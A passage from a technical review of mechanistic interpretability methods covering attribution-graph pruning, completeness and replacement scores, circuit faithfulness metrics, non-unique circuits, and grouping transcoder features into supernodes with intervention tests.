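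The gain is also small compared with the standard deviation, which was about 0.6 for both versions of FAP at 50 features, so synergy may make little difference on any one prompt. On Gemma-2-2B, direct patching scored 0.81 at this size and FAP-Synergy 0.82. On a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions, FAP-Synergy improved Llama's score from 0.78 to 0.74.

On this task, even the best small circuits left out much of the models' behaviour. With 50 features, FAP-Synergy recovered on average 30% of Llama's preference for the right name, relative to a corrupted baseline, and 34% of Gemma's. With 200 features, it recovered 43% and 55%. Chen and colleagues focus on circuits with no more than 200 features because they believe larger ones are hard for people to understand, but they did not test this on readers.

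### How much to leave to pruning

A researcher who wants a small graph can train a transcoder with very few active features, prune heavily, or do some of both. In their joint replication of circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues tested which combination works best. They trained CLTs on GPT-2 with different values of L0, pruned the resulting graphs at different thresholds, and compared graphs of similar final size by replacement score.

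Combining training with moderate pruning gave better scores than relying on training alone or pruning too much. This is the basis for the advice to train with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, for example 100 to 200 per token for a graph with 20.

A likely reason is that a transcoder has to work on any text, while pruning can take the prompt and the output into account. A feature that doesn't help explain "Austin" may be needed on another prompt. Training with a strong sparsity penalty can remove that feature everywhere, while pruning removes it only from graphs where it has little influence. But if the transcoder has far too many active features, it may split each step of the computation among so many that a small graph cannot include enough of them.

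Anthropic's settings are at the upper end of the recommended range. With the largest CLTs, a tenfold cut leaves about 9 active features per token on 18L and 24 on Haiku. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds because early trials suggested this gave interpretable graphs.

The estimate of five to ten times comes from small CLTs with one type of activation function, ReLU, on a model much smaller than Haiku. It depends on the replacement score, which does not measure how easily people understand the features. Training with a higher L0 also increases the compute each graph needs, because each active feature needs its own backward pass unless the researcher limits how many to explore. The circuit-tracer download page lists a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes. On a prompt of 100 tokens, a transcoder with an L0 of 200 would have about 20,000 active features, so circuit-tracer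 would leave out more than half of them before pruning.

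## What a readable graph leaves out

Deleting nodes makes a graph easier to read but can also remove part of the explanation, so researchers need to measure how much is lost. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores that count error nodes as gaps in the explanation. In a pruned graph, the deleted nodes count as gaps too.

### Scoring what remains

The completeness score considers each node's inputs separately. Let $e_t$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes from gaps, and let $I_t$ be the node's influence on the output. For an output node, $I_t$ is the probability of its token. Then

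$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,(1 - e_t)}{\sum_t I_t}$$

The replacement score considers whole paths. Anyone who traces a path back from the output eventually reaches either a token of the prompt or a gap, since neither has inputs in the graph. If $P_{tokens}$ and $P_{gaps}$ are the total strengths of the paths that end in each way, then

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{P_{tokens}}{P_{tokens} + P_{gaps}}$$

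One gap disqualifies a whole path here, while the completeness score still gives credit for the other steps.

In the worked example of pruning, a threshold of 0.8 kept only the token $e_1$ and the feature $f_1$. The feature supplies 60% of the output's input and gets all of its input from the token. If the output token has a probability of 1, completeness is (1 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.75 and the replacement score is 0.6, both below the threshold of 0.8.

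Ameisen and colleagues pruned one real graph at four thresholds. The graph came from another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model 18L completes with "SG".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Removing the first nodes reduces completeness only slightly. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes but reduces completeness by 0.12, which is about ten times as much per node.

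At the default threshold, 30% of the input to the remaining nodes, weighted by influence, comes from sources the reader cannot see. Across their prompts, Ameisen and colleagues can usually cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing completeness by only 20%. They also describe this as a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained, but that overstates how much the graph still explains, because gaps accumulate along a path. If 70% of the input is visible at each step and a path has 2.3 steps, the average they reported for a CLT graph, only about 44% of the influence can be traced back to the prompt.

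The same threshold can also leave graphs of very different sizes. At a threshold of 0.7, Patel and colleagues' graphs of Gemma-2-2B kept about 585 features, more than 20 times the number of nodes in the acronym graph. The prompts and models differed, but the transcoders probably matter too. Patel and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, which produce longer chains of features, so more features are needed to reach the threshold.

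The researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.4 to get graphs of between 40 and 80 features. Even then, 99 of 100 graphs for questions like the Dallas one still contained features for the step they were looking for, the intermediate state or country. A low threshold can therefore preserve the main idea of a simple mechanism, but readers can't tell how large a paper's graphs are if it reports only the threshold.

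### What is missing before pruning

Some omissions do not affect either score. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the most serious one with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which a model should continue with "Sally". Even a two-layer model without MLPs can do this using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed. Here, these heads attend to "Sally" because it follows "Aunt", which is also the last word of the text.

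The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku does not explain why the model attended to the earlier "Sally", because the method holds attention patterns constant. The graph has edges from features for the word "Sally" to "say Sally" features and to the output, so a reader learns only that the model said "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this could be considered a step backwards, since earlier methods could explain induction heads.

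These edges start at explained nodes, so they raise the graph's completeness score. A graph could score 1 and still omit the only interesting part of the computation. The interventions in *Circuit Tracing* would not reveal the omission either, because Ameisen and colleagues also kept attention patterns fixed during them.

A word that mainly affects where the model attends can also look irrelevant in a graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is why "National" has hardly any influence on the answer "DAG" in the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group".

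The graph also leaves out inactive features, even though a model may give an answer because a feature stayed off. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features, which the graph omits, were inactive. Researchers can add a feature by hand if they already suspect it matters, but otherwise they have tens of millions of inactive features to choose from.

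Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin and looking for features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair. They also suggest ablating active features one at a time to see which inactive ones switch on. Both approaches require extra runs of the model, and the first requires someone to think of a suitable comparison.

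Reconstruction error is the only omission of this kind that lowers the scores. In their joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are often common enough to block the important circuits. Larger dictionaries would reduce the error, as would training on the kind of text under study. Ameisen and colleagues also propose tracing what influenced an error node, which would let the reader continue past it even though the node itself would remain uninterpretable.

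Neither score can detect a wrong label, because a mislabelled feature counts as explained.

### Adding attention back

A head decides how much to attend from one position to another by computing a score from the residual streams at both. If $x_q$ is the stream at the position that is attending and $x_k$ the stream at the position it might attend to, the score is $x_q^T W_{QK}\,x_k$, where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that belongs to the head. Each stream is largely a sum of feature contributions, so the score is a sum over pairs of features:

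$$x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k \approx \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \; d_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, d_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the first position, and $d_i$ is the direction it writes to. The same symbols with $j$ describe the features at the second position. The approximation ignores errors and normalisation. A large positive term means two features together increase attention. On the Aunt Sally prompt, one such pair could be a feature for "Aunt" at the last position and a feature at "Sally" for names that follow "Aunt".

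Adding the pairs of features that account for attention would recover the missing explanation but make the graph much larger. An ordinary edge connects two features, while an account of attention needs a pair of features to explain why information moved along that edge. If 235 features contribute at each position, which is Haiku's average number of active features, one head has about 55,000 pairs for a single pair of positions. Ameisen and colleagues foresaw this quadratic growth and warned that the interesting behaviour could be spread over several heads, in which case examining heads one at a time may mislead.

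In July 2025, Anthropic researchers published a method that uses these pairs. It also calculates how much of an edge each attention head carries, so a reader can start with the most important heads and examine only their largest pairs. When Lindsey and colleagues wrote their joint replication, nobody had reproduced this attention method on open-source models.

Sparser attention also reduces the problem, as Draye and colleagues found with their fine-tuned GPT-2, but explanations of the fine-tuned model may not apply to the original.

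### What the final diagram drops

The diagrams in papers are much smaller than pruned graphs because researchers choose which nodes to show. Ameisen and colleagues often leave out "boring" features that the model needs, such as those indicating that the text is a maths problem. They deliberately did not measure whether the parts shown in the diagrams could produce the behaviour without the rest.

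People who annotate graphs by hand seem to leave out most of the features. In Patel and colleagues' data on 15 hand-annotated graphs, the groups contained an average of 33.7 features per graph. That is roughly 6% if the annotators chose from graphs of about 585 features, but they may have used a different pruning threshold, so the true share could differ.

Leaving out most of the graph can be reasonable, since someone who asks how a model adds 36 and 59 probably doesn't need to hear that it recognised a sum. But nobody knows how much the model's answer depends on the dropped features, or whether some of them do something more interesting than their labels suggest.

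Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing a family of similar prompts and ignoring the features that are active on all of them. This would replace personal judgement with a rule, but which features the rule ignores would depend on the family. If every prompt were an addition problem, the rule would ignore a feature for maths problems because it is active on all of them. If the family also included phone numbers and dates, the rule would keep this feature, which might explain why the model added at all.

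### Sufficient circuits with missing backups

Researchers who look for a circuit for a whole task usually measure sufficiency. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the standard example. It studies how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from that name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

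Let $F$ be the average logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. To run the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every other head with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. They then applied three criteria:

- Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ should be small.
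- Completeness requires the two to stay similar when both lose the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, $|F(M \setminus K) - F(C \setminus K)|$ should be small.
- Minimality requires every head $v$ to matter. There should be some set $K$ for which $|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\}))|$ is large.

This faithfulness criterion compares performance only, and the completeness criterion has nothing to do with Anthropic's completeness score, despite the name.

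Wang and colleagues explain why they need the second criterion with the example of a model that contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the right answer. An account that describes only one of them is perfectly faithful but omits half of the mechanism. Removing the described circuit reveals the omission, because the model still gives the right answer using the other circuit, which the account doesn't include.

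Something similar happened in GPT-2 when Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once. The logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The researchers added the eight most influential of these to the circuit as "backup name movers". They suspect the backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any single part.

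The full circuit had a logit difference 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so it recovered 87% of the model's performance. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed as little as 1% of the original difference. The circuit also stayed close to the model when the researchers removed heads at random or a whole class at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging set of heads to remove, the gap between the circuit and the model reached 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete. The sets that exposed this combined heads from several classes in ways the researchers could not interpret.

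They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads or the "negative" heads, which push against the right answer. Its performance differed from the model's by only 0.1, less than the fuller circuit's did. Leaving out the negative heads may have made up for other missing parts. Someone who looked only at faithfulness would prefer the simpler circuit, but removing heads at random easily showed that it was less complete.

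Both circuits relied on parts of the model that do not appear in the diagram. Wang and colleagues left all the MLPs running in every test. Disabling any single MLP after the first did little harm, but disabling all of the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads are sufficient only when the MLPs are running.

An attribution graph can also miss backups because it shows only active features, and some backups become active only after another feature fails. Their absence does not lower the completeness score. Ameisen and colleagues often find several mechanisms contributing in parallel, so they think a part can be worth showing even if it isn't strictly necessary.

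### How the test changes the score

Even a simple faithfulness score depends on how researchers remove the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices:

- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads or neurons
- whether to remove nodes, edges or whole paths
- what to put in place of the removed activity
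- which token positions to change
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit itself or everything outside it

Among seven earlier studies, no two made the same six choices about method. Wang and colleagues, for instance, described their circuit in terms of edges but tested it by removing nodes. Miller and colleagues retested this circuit and others, and found that seemingly insignificant changes in method could greatly affect the scores.

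The replacement value determines what the circuit has to do. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head provides, including information that is the same for every prompt, whereas replacing it with an average removes only what varies between prompts. The average head output in Wang's sentences still conveys that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zeros, the circuit would also have to produce the expectation of a name. Averaging therefore does automatically what Anthropic's researchers do by hand when they leave boring features out of a diagram.

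The choice also changed the size of Drori's pronoun circuit about tenfold, so a node count can depend on that choice as well as on the size of the mechanism.

Depending on its direction, the test can also let parts of the model outside the circuit affect the result. If a researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's normal activity, the restored signal can travel through edges outside the circuit, and those edges might contribute to the result. If the researcher instead runs the normal prompt and corrupts every edge outside the circuit, the signal can only travel through the circuit. Both tests compare the result with the full model, but the second is stricter about which parts may contribute.

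A circuit's faithfulness can also depend on the choice of prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects that was found using sentences with two people. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on such sentences, −0.41 when they contained filler and −0.62 when they mentioned three people. Because faithfulness was low even on the original type of sentence, this is weak evidence about good circuits, but a single score would have hidden the differences between prompts.

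A score is arguably still useful if everyone reports the method and uses the same one for each circuit they compare. Miller and colleagues ask for clearer claims and don't recommend abandoning the tests. For example, a test with averages supports the claim "these heads choose between the two names, given that a name comes next", but not the broader claim "these heads identify indirect objects".

### Several circuits for one behaviour

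A perfect score would not show that a circuit is the right explanation if several different circuits could achieve it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

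They found multiple circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and multiple ways to interpret the neurons in a given circuit as logic gates. Many interpretations are possible because there is more than one way to compute XOR. For example, a network could check that at least one input is true but not both, or it could check whether each input is true alone and combine the results.

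Méloux and colleagues then started instead with two candidate algorithms. They changed intermediate values in each algorithm, made the corresponding changes in the network, and compared the outputs. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, each in several locations. Interventions are usually stronger evidence than matching outputs alone, but here they could not single out one explanation either.

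XOR has only four possible inputs, so it is unusually easy to match. A task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out more candidate explanations, but more than one may still remain. Many of the circuits that Drori found for pronouns used a rule that the model did not follow. Testing those circuits on new sentences revealed the mismatch, which suggests that varied tests help even when they cannot prove that an explanation is unique.

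Another answer is that more than one of the circuits may be real. If a network contains two parallel circuits, an account must include both to meet the criteria of Wang and colleagues, so there is no need to choose between them. This does not help when the same neurons fit two incompatible interpretations.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who wants to predict or control a model may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. Wang and colleagues used their incomplete circuit to predict an error in GPT-2. The circuit identifies the wrong name by detecting that it is repeated, so they added a sentence that repeated the correct name too. GPT-2 then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the added sentence mentioned the wrong name instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not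 cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

For people who want to know what the model really does, Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria or a combination of tests. Attribution graphs do not avoid the issue. The calculation gives one graph for a given prompt and transcoder, but a different transcoder gives a different graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that two transcoders that differ only in their random starting values share few features.

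### Putting a price on simplicity

Miller and colleagues cite the researcher Lee Sharkey's proposal that an ideal circuit should balance faithfulness, completeness and simplicity, with simplicity measured by description length. Without the simplicity requirement, the best circuit would always be the whole network, because it is perfectly faithful and complete.

Statisticians have a standard way to make such a trade, called minimum description length. It adds the number of bits needed to state an explanation to the number needed to correct its mistakes:

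$$L_{total} = L(C) + L(D \mid C), \qquad L(D \mid C) = -\sum_{n} \log_2 p_C(y_n)$$

Here $C$ is the circuit, $D$ is the set of outputs to explain, and $p_C(y_n)$ is the probability that the circuit gives to the model's output on prompt $n$. Suppose a model has 1,024 possible nodes. Naming a node takes 10 bits, so naming an edge by its two nodes takes 20. An edge belongs in the circuit if it improves the circuit's predictions enough to save 50 bits over all the prompts, but not if it saves only 5, because the total is then shorter without it.

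This rule can determine how much to prune, but the answer depends on the number of prompts. An edge that saves a tenth of a bit per prompt is worth including for 1,000 prompts but not for 100. For a single prompt, describing any graph takes more bits than it saves, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, stating which token the model produced takes only about 17 bits, fewer than describing one edge in the example. Lindsey and colleagues describe attribution graphs as execution traces, which record how a model computed 57 + 39 rather than how it adds in general. Justifying such a graph by description length would require counting the internal activity it explains as well as the output.

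Bits are also a poor measure of reading effort. The 20 bits for an edge identify two features, but the reader still has to learn what each one represents.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed another way to judge mechanistic explanations, which is to turn them into proofs that a model reaches at least a certain accuracy. They tested this on a small transformer trained to output the largest number in a short list. There are about 16.8 million possible lists of four numbers with 64 possible values each. Someone could prove the model's exact accuracy by running it on all of them, without understanding how it works.

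If someone knows that the model attends to the largest number in a list and copies it, they can check those two steps separately, which takes far fewer calculations. The proof must then allow for the worst case in everything else the model does. If the parts outside the explanation could together make a wrong answer score higher than the right one on some list, the proof cannot count that list as correct, even if the model gets it right. Shorter proofs therefore tend to guarantee a lower accuracy than the model achieves.

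Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random starting points. More faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of a similar length. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure accumulated. Such errors may not show up in an ablation test if they cancel out on the sampled prompts, but a proof has to allow for the case where they all add up in the same direction.

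Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that combine permutations of five objects. Their explanation led to a proof that ran three times as fast as checking every input, and for 45% of the networks it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. Earlier published explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. Attribution graphs of language models are much further from this standard. When a graph leaves out 30% of the input to the important nodes, a worst-case calculation probably could not rule out a different answer.

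## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

Grouping makes a graph smaller by merging nodes rather than deleting them, as pruning does. A supernode, such as "Texas" in the Dallas graph, is a group of nodes drawn as one labelled box because they play a similar role on the prompt. The box hides how its members differ and how they affect one another, so the diagram is accurate only if those details don't matter for the question being asked.

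Ameisen and colleagues introduce supernodes with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which 18L completes with "DAG". Three features are active on "Digital", and each responds to the word in different cases and contexts. For an acronym, only the word's first letter matters. All three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into a "Digital" supernode.

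The diagram for this prompt has nine supernodes. "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate "say D_", "say _A" and "say _G", where an underscore stands for any letter. These feed into "say DA_" and "say DAG", which promote the answer. The remaining supernode contains features for continuing an acronym.

### What the members should have in common

Features can resemble one another in several ways:

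- They can have related meanings. A "basketball discussion" supernode from another prompt contains features for players, for moves such as dunks and for shooting percentages.
- They can respond to the same input, as the three "Digital" features do.
- They can promote the same output tokens, as the features in "say DAG" do.
- They can have the same neighbours, with edges from and to the same nodes.

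Ameisen and colleagues group features by whichever similarity matters for their claim about the mechanism, and this choice can change the groups. For 18L on the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the "say a sport" supernode includes a feature that the researchers labelled "don't say a popular sport". The feature belongs there by topic, but grouping by effect on the output would separate it from features that promote popular sports. A reader who sees only the supernode's label would not know that it contains both kinds of feature.

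Whatever kind of similarity researchers use to group features, they generally want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. If half the members activated a later node and the other half inhibited it, a single arrow could not show both effects.

Their own supernodes mostly meet these criteria. The "Digital" features have edges of +0.098, +0.045 and +0.017 to one of the "say DA_" features. The three "Group" features have small, mixed edges to the same feature (+0.007, −0.005 and −0.011). Features for the word "group" all have positive edges to a "say DAG" feature, which matters more for the answer. In the "basketball discussion" supernode, one late feature receives +0.201 from another member and between −0.007 and −0.022 from three others, so the members promote it overall, but not every member does so individually.

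The sign of an edge to the output also needs care. That late basketball feature favours "basketball" over "football", even though its negative edge to "basketball" (−0.012) seems to contradict its label. It lowers both logits, but it lowers the "football" logit more (−0.045), and probabilities depend on the differences between logits.

### Why similar features recur

Ameisen and colleagues consider several explanations for why one graph contains so many similar features, but don't settle on any of them. One possible contributor is feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a general concept into features for narrower contexts.

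The other reason graphs contain similar features is amplification, which produced the chain of Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph. In many models, including 18L, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so after normalisation an early layer's output becomes relatively weaker unless later layers strengthen it. CLTs can merge such chains, so amplification should explain fewer of the similar features in their graphs.

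Merging six features restores a single step of the model's computation if the dictionary had split that step, but removes part of the mechanism if the model itself uses the six features differently. The graph alone does not show which is true. Ameisen and colleagues think that, in either case, a single feature is often best understood as a partial contributor to one component of the mechanism.

### Calculating edges between supernodes

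After merging nodes, the researchers need a weight for each arrow between the boxes. For a source group $S$ and a target group $T$, Ameisen and colleagues use

$$E_{S \to T} = \frac{\sum_{t \in T} f_t \sum_{s \in S} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t \in T} f_t}$$

The name "frac_external" suggests that $f_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. $A'_{ts}$ is then presumably the share of $t$'s input that comes from source $s$, as in the pruning calculation. Some arrows in the diagrams are negative, so these shares would have to keep their signs.

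On this reading, the formula adds up what each target node receives from the source group, then averages over the target nodes. Nodes that depend heavily on their own group count for less. Suppose the target group has two nodes. Node $t_1$ takes 0.5 of its input from the source group and nothing from its own group. Node $t_2$ takes 0.2 from the source group and 0.6 from $t_1$. Then $f$ is 1.0 for $t_1$ and 0.4 for $t_2$, and the edge is

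$$\frac{1.0 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.2}{1.0 + 0.4} \approx 0.41$$

A plain average of 0.5 and 0.2 would give 0.35, which understates the connection because $t_2$ also receives the source's signal through $t_1$. With that route included, $t_2$ gets 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 of its input from the source group, the same as $t_1$. The weighted average is closer to 0.5 but still too low. It would also make the arrows into this group add up to only 0.83, because the remaining 0.17 belongs to the hidden edge from $t_1$ to $t_2$.

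Merging features can create false routes, whatever formula is used for the weights. Suppose feature $a$ activates $b_1$, feature $b_2$ activates $c$, and no route leads from $a$ to $c$. If an analyst merges $b_1$ and $b_2$ into a supernode $B$, the diagram shows $a$ activating $B$ and $B$ activating $c$, and a reader will conclude that $a$ affects $c$. The rule that members should promote each other reduces this risk, since a real route exists if $b_1$ activates $b_2$. An analyst can check directly by suppressing $a$ in the model and seeing whether $c$ changes.

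### How the interventions work

Ameisen and colleagues test supernodes with constrained patching. They run the model normally and record the output of every MLP. They then run it again and, up to a chosen layer, replace each MLP's output with the recorded value plus the change they want to make to the supernode's contribution. After that layer, the model's own MLPs run as usual. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout. A strength of −1 negates the original activation of every feature in the supernode, so 3 becomes −3.

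Adding the change at every layer while the model runs would be simpler, but it could count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes to layers 2 and 3, and in the original model the activity in layer 2 causes the activity in layer 3. Changing layer 2 would already change layer 3, and the researchers would then change it again. Using recorded values avoids this, but it also stops features inside the patched range from having their normal effects there.

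With this set-up, the direct effects of one feature on another are almost certain to match the graph, because the intervention changes the first feature's output by a known amount and that change travels along the same fixed paths that the edge weight sums over. The predicted effect is guaranteed if the patch ends at the layer where the second feature takes its input, and very likely otherwise.

Suppose a graph shows A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. When the researchers suppress A, B falls automatically. The useful test is whether C and the word also respond, because that depends on how the model's own MLPs process the change. This test would also expose a false route through a supernode.

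Another option, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the patched range after each change. This captures indirect effects within that range, but errors can build up as features are repeatedly encoded and decoded. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph because the change is more precise. Hanna and colleagues implemented both methods in the circuit-tracer library, with iterative patching as the default, and the two may give different results.

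### Results for the acronym

Suppressing the "Group" supernode at −1 reduced the probability of "DAG" from 99% to 1%. The most likely outputs became "ADA" at 85%, "DAM" at 4% and "DAN" at 3%. Ameisen and colleagues point out that these alternatives still contain "DA". Two of the other supernodes fell to zero activity, while the rest stayed between 66% and 105% of their original level. These results fit the diagram if the model gets the G separately from the D and the A.

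Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened both the supernode for the matching letter and "say DA_". The effect on "say DA_" is only partly a knock-on effect of weakening the letter supernode. The graph also contains direct edges from the "Digital" and "Analytics" features to "say DA_", and the method nearly guarantees effects along those edges.

Another experiment separates direct from indirect effects more clearly. In the graph, the "Analytics" features reach the output mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each "Analytics" feature individually at a strength of −10, starting from layer 1, and varied the layer where the patch ended. They expected the effect on "DAG" to level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a patch that covers the later supernodes prevents them from responding. The interventions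 did work best when they ended before those layers. If "Analytics" mainly affected the output directly, extending the patch should not have weakened the effect.

The number of features in a supernode can affect its test results. At −1, suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the output. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to "say _A" containing one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and partly to its acting through "say DA_". At −5, suppressing "say _A" did have an effect. Someone who compared the supernodes at −1 might conclude that the D matters more to the model's output than the A, when the difference could come from how many features the analyst put in each supernode.

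### Results for Michael Jordan and addition

The diagram for the Michael Jordan prompt has two main paths. Features for "plays" and "sport" promote sports in general, including basketball and football. Features for Michael Jordan activate "basketball discussion" features, which raise basketball relative to football. Some supernodes also have direct edges to the answer.

Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either the "sport" or the "Michael Jordan" supernode had a large effect on the answer and a smaller effect on the other supernode. They take this as confirmation that the two paths run in parallel. But information only moves forwards through the text, so suppressing "sport" could not have affected features on the earlier word "Jordan", whether or not the paths are parallel. The useful evidence is therefore that "sport" remained comparatively active when "Michael Jordan" was suppressed.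 Suppressing "basketball discussion" also had a large effect on the answer, as expected if it is an intermediate step.

An addition problem allowed more specific predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 with one group of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit path, including the features for adding 6 and 9 and for sums ending in 5. The path for approximate size stayed mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, which has the correct first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9.

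By the same logic, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 9 should have produced the last digit of 6 + 6, giving 92, but the model output 91. Ameisen and colleagues therefore warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The evidence that the two paths are separate is stronger than the evidence for any account of how the model produced the wrong digit.

### Objections to hand-made groups

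The most obvious problem is that another analyst might choose different groups. The researchers left a feature for "digital" in compound nouns out of the "Digital" supernode, although its edge to the "say DA_" feature (+0.016) is almost the same as that of the supernode's weakest member (+0.017). On the basketball prompt, they put several celebrity features in the Michael Jordan supernode but left out one for famous athletes and coaches. There may be good reasons for these decisions, but the diagram does not show them.

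Ameisen and colleagues agree that grouping is "inherently somewhat subjective" but argue that it is important for making key mechanisms clear. They did not measure how coherent their groups are, but published the features so that readers could judge. They also tried to cluster features automatically, by their decoder vectors or their connections in the graph, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Later work, including *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, has returned to this problem.

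Some members also have meanings that do not fit the label. The Michael Jordan supernode includes features that respond to "Jordan" but also to "rhythm" and "relax", the Old West, or "conditioner" (especially after "air"). One member is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues include such features if they share something relevant to the prompt. This is reasonable for a graph of a single prompt, where the name "Jordan" is probably why they are active. Leaving them out would also lose part of the signal, since the four features with clearly mixed meanings supply about a fifth (0.062 of 0.303) of the supernode's listed input to the late basketball feature.

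A supernode made for one prompt can work poorly on other text. A text about hair conditioner could activate part of the "Michael Jordan" group, so the group would be a poor detector for Jordan. A different prompt about him might activate a different subset of the features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to study whether a mechanism generalises across prompts. They also say that manual grouping is labour-intensive and probably loses information.

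Another objection is that the interventions are too coarse to validate the groups. The researchers usually suppress all of a group's members together and check whether activity in other groups rises or falls. If five members behave as labelled and a sixth does something else, the combined effect may still look right. The "Analytics" experiment is an exception because it tested the features one at a time. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" and say that, ideally, they would be able to predict how any feature at any layer affects any other feature.

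The researchers also chose which layers to patch after seeing the results. For each supernode in the acronym graph, they used the range of layers that most reduced the score of the correct answer. This makes the effects look larger than they would with a range fixed in advance, and makes their sizes difficult to compare. This choice is less likely to explain the pattern of effects on the other supernodes, because the researchers did not choose the range to produce it.

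Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of intervention strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and say they often have to set features to negative multiples of their original values to change the output meaningfully. If a supernode contained everything the model used for a step, setting its features to zero should usually be enough. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the features play the expected role. A supernode may therefore be labeled correctly but leave out much of the step it represents.

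Grouping features also cannot recover a step that the features never represented. In the Boolean-logic example from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the circuit would show the same shortcut however the CLT's features were grouped.

These problems are probably worse for concepts that are less precise than numbers or letters. When they studied addition, Ameisen and colleagues could see how features for particular pairs of digits combined into features for sums, and how those combined into more precise ones. But they suspect that labels such as "harmful request" and "unknown entity" group together features with different, specialised roles. A diagram with those labels could correctly predict a refusal while hiding most of the steps that lead to it.

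## Automating the grouping and labelling of features

Grouping features into supernodes by hand can take hours, and two researchers may group the same features differently. Software could apply one procedure to every graph, but it needs evidence that two features are alike, and three pipelines use different kinds. Probe prompting compares how features respond to a set of related prompts. ADAG compares which words of the prompt drive each neuron and which outputs the neuron promotes. A pipeline by Patel and colleagues has a language model sort short descriptions of the features.

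### Comparing responses to related prompts

A feature's response to a single prompt is often ambiguous. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) gives the example of a feature that responds weakly to the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The feature could detect the word "is", or it could help the model name whatever comes next.

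The pipeline has a language model pick out the main concepts in a prompt and write four or five probe prompts about them, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". In that probe, one feature responded to "is", just before "Austin". It responded most strongly to "the" just before "capital city" in another probe, and hardly at all to "is" in "A state in the United States is Texas". The pipeline therefore labels it "Say (capital)" rather than as a detector for "is".

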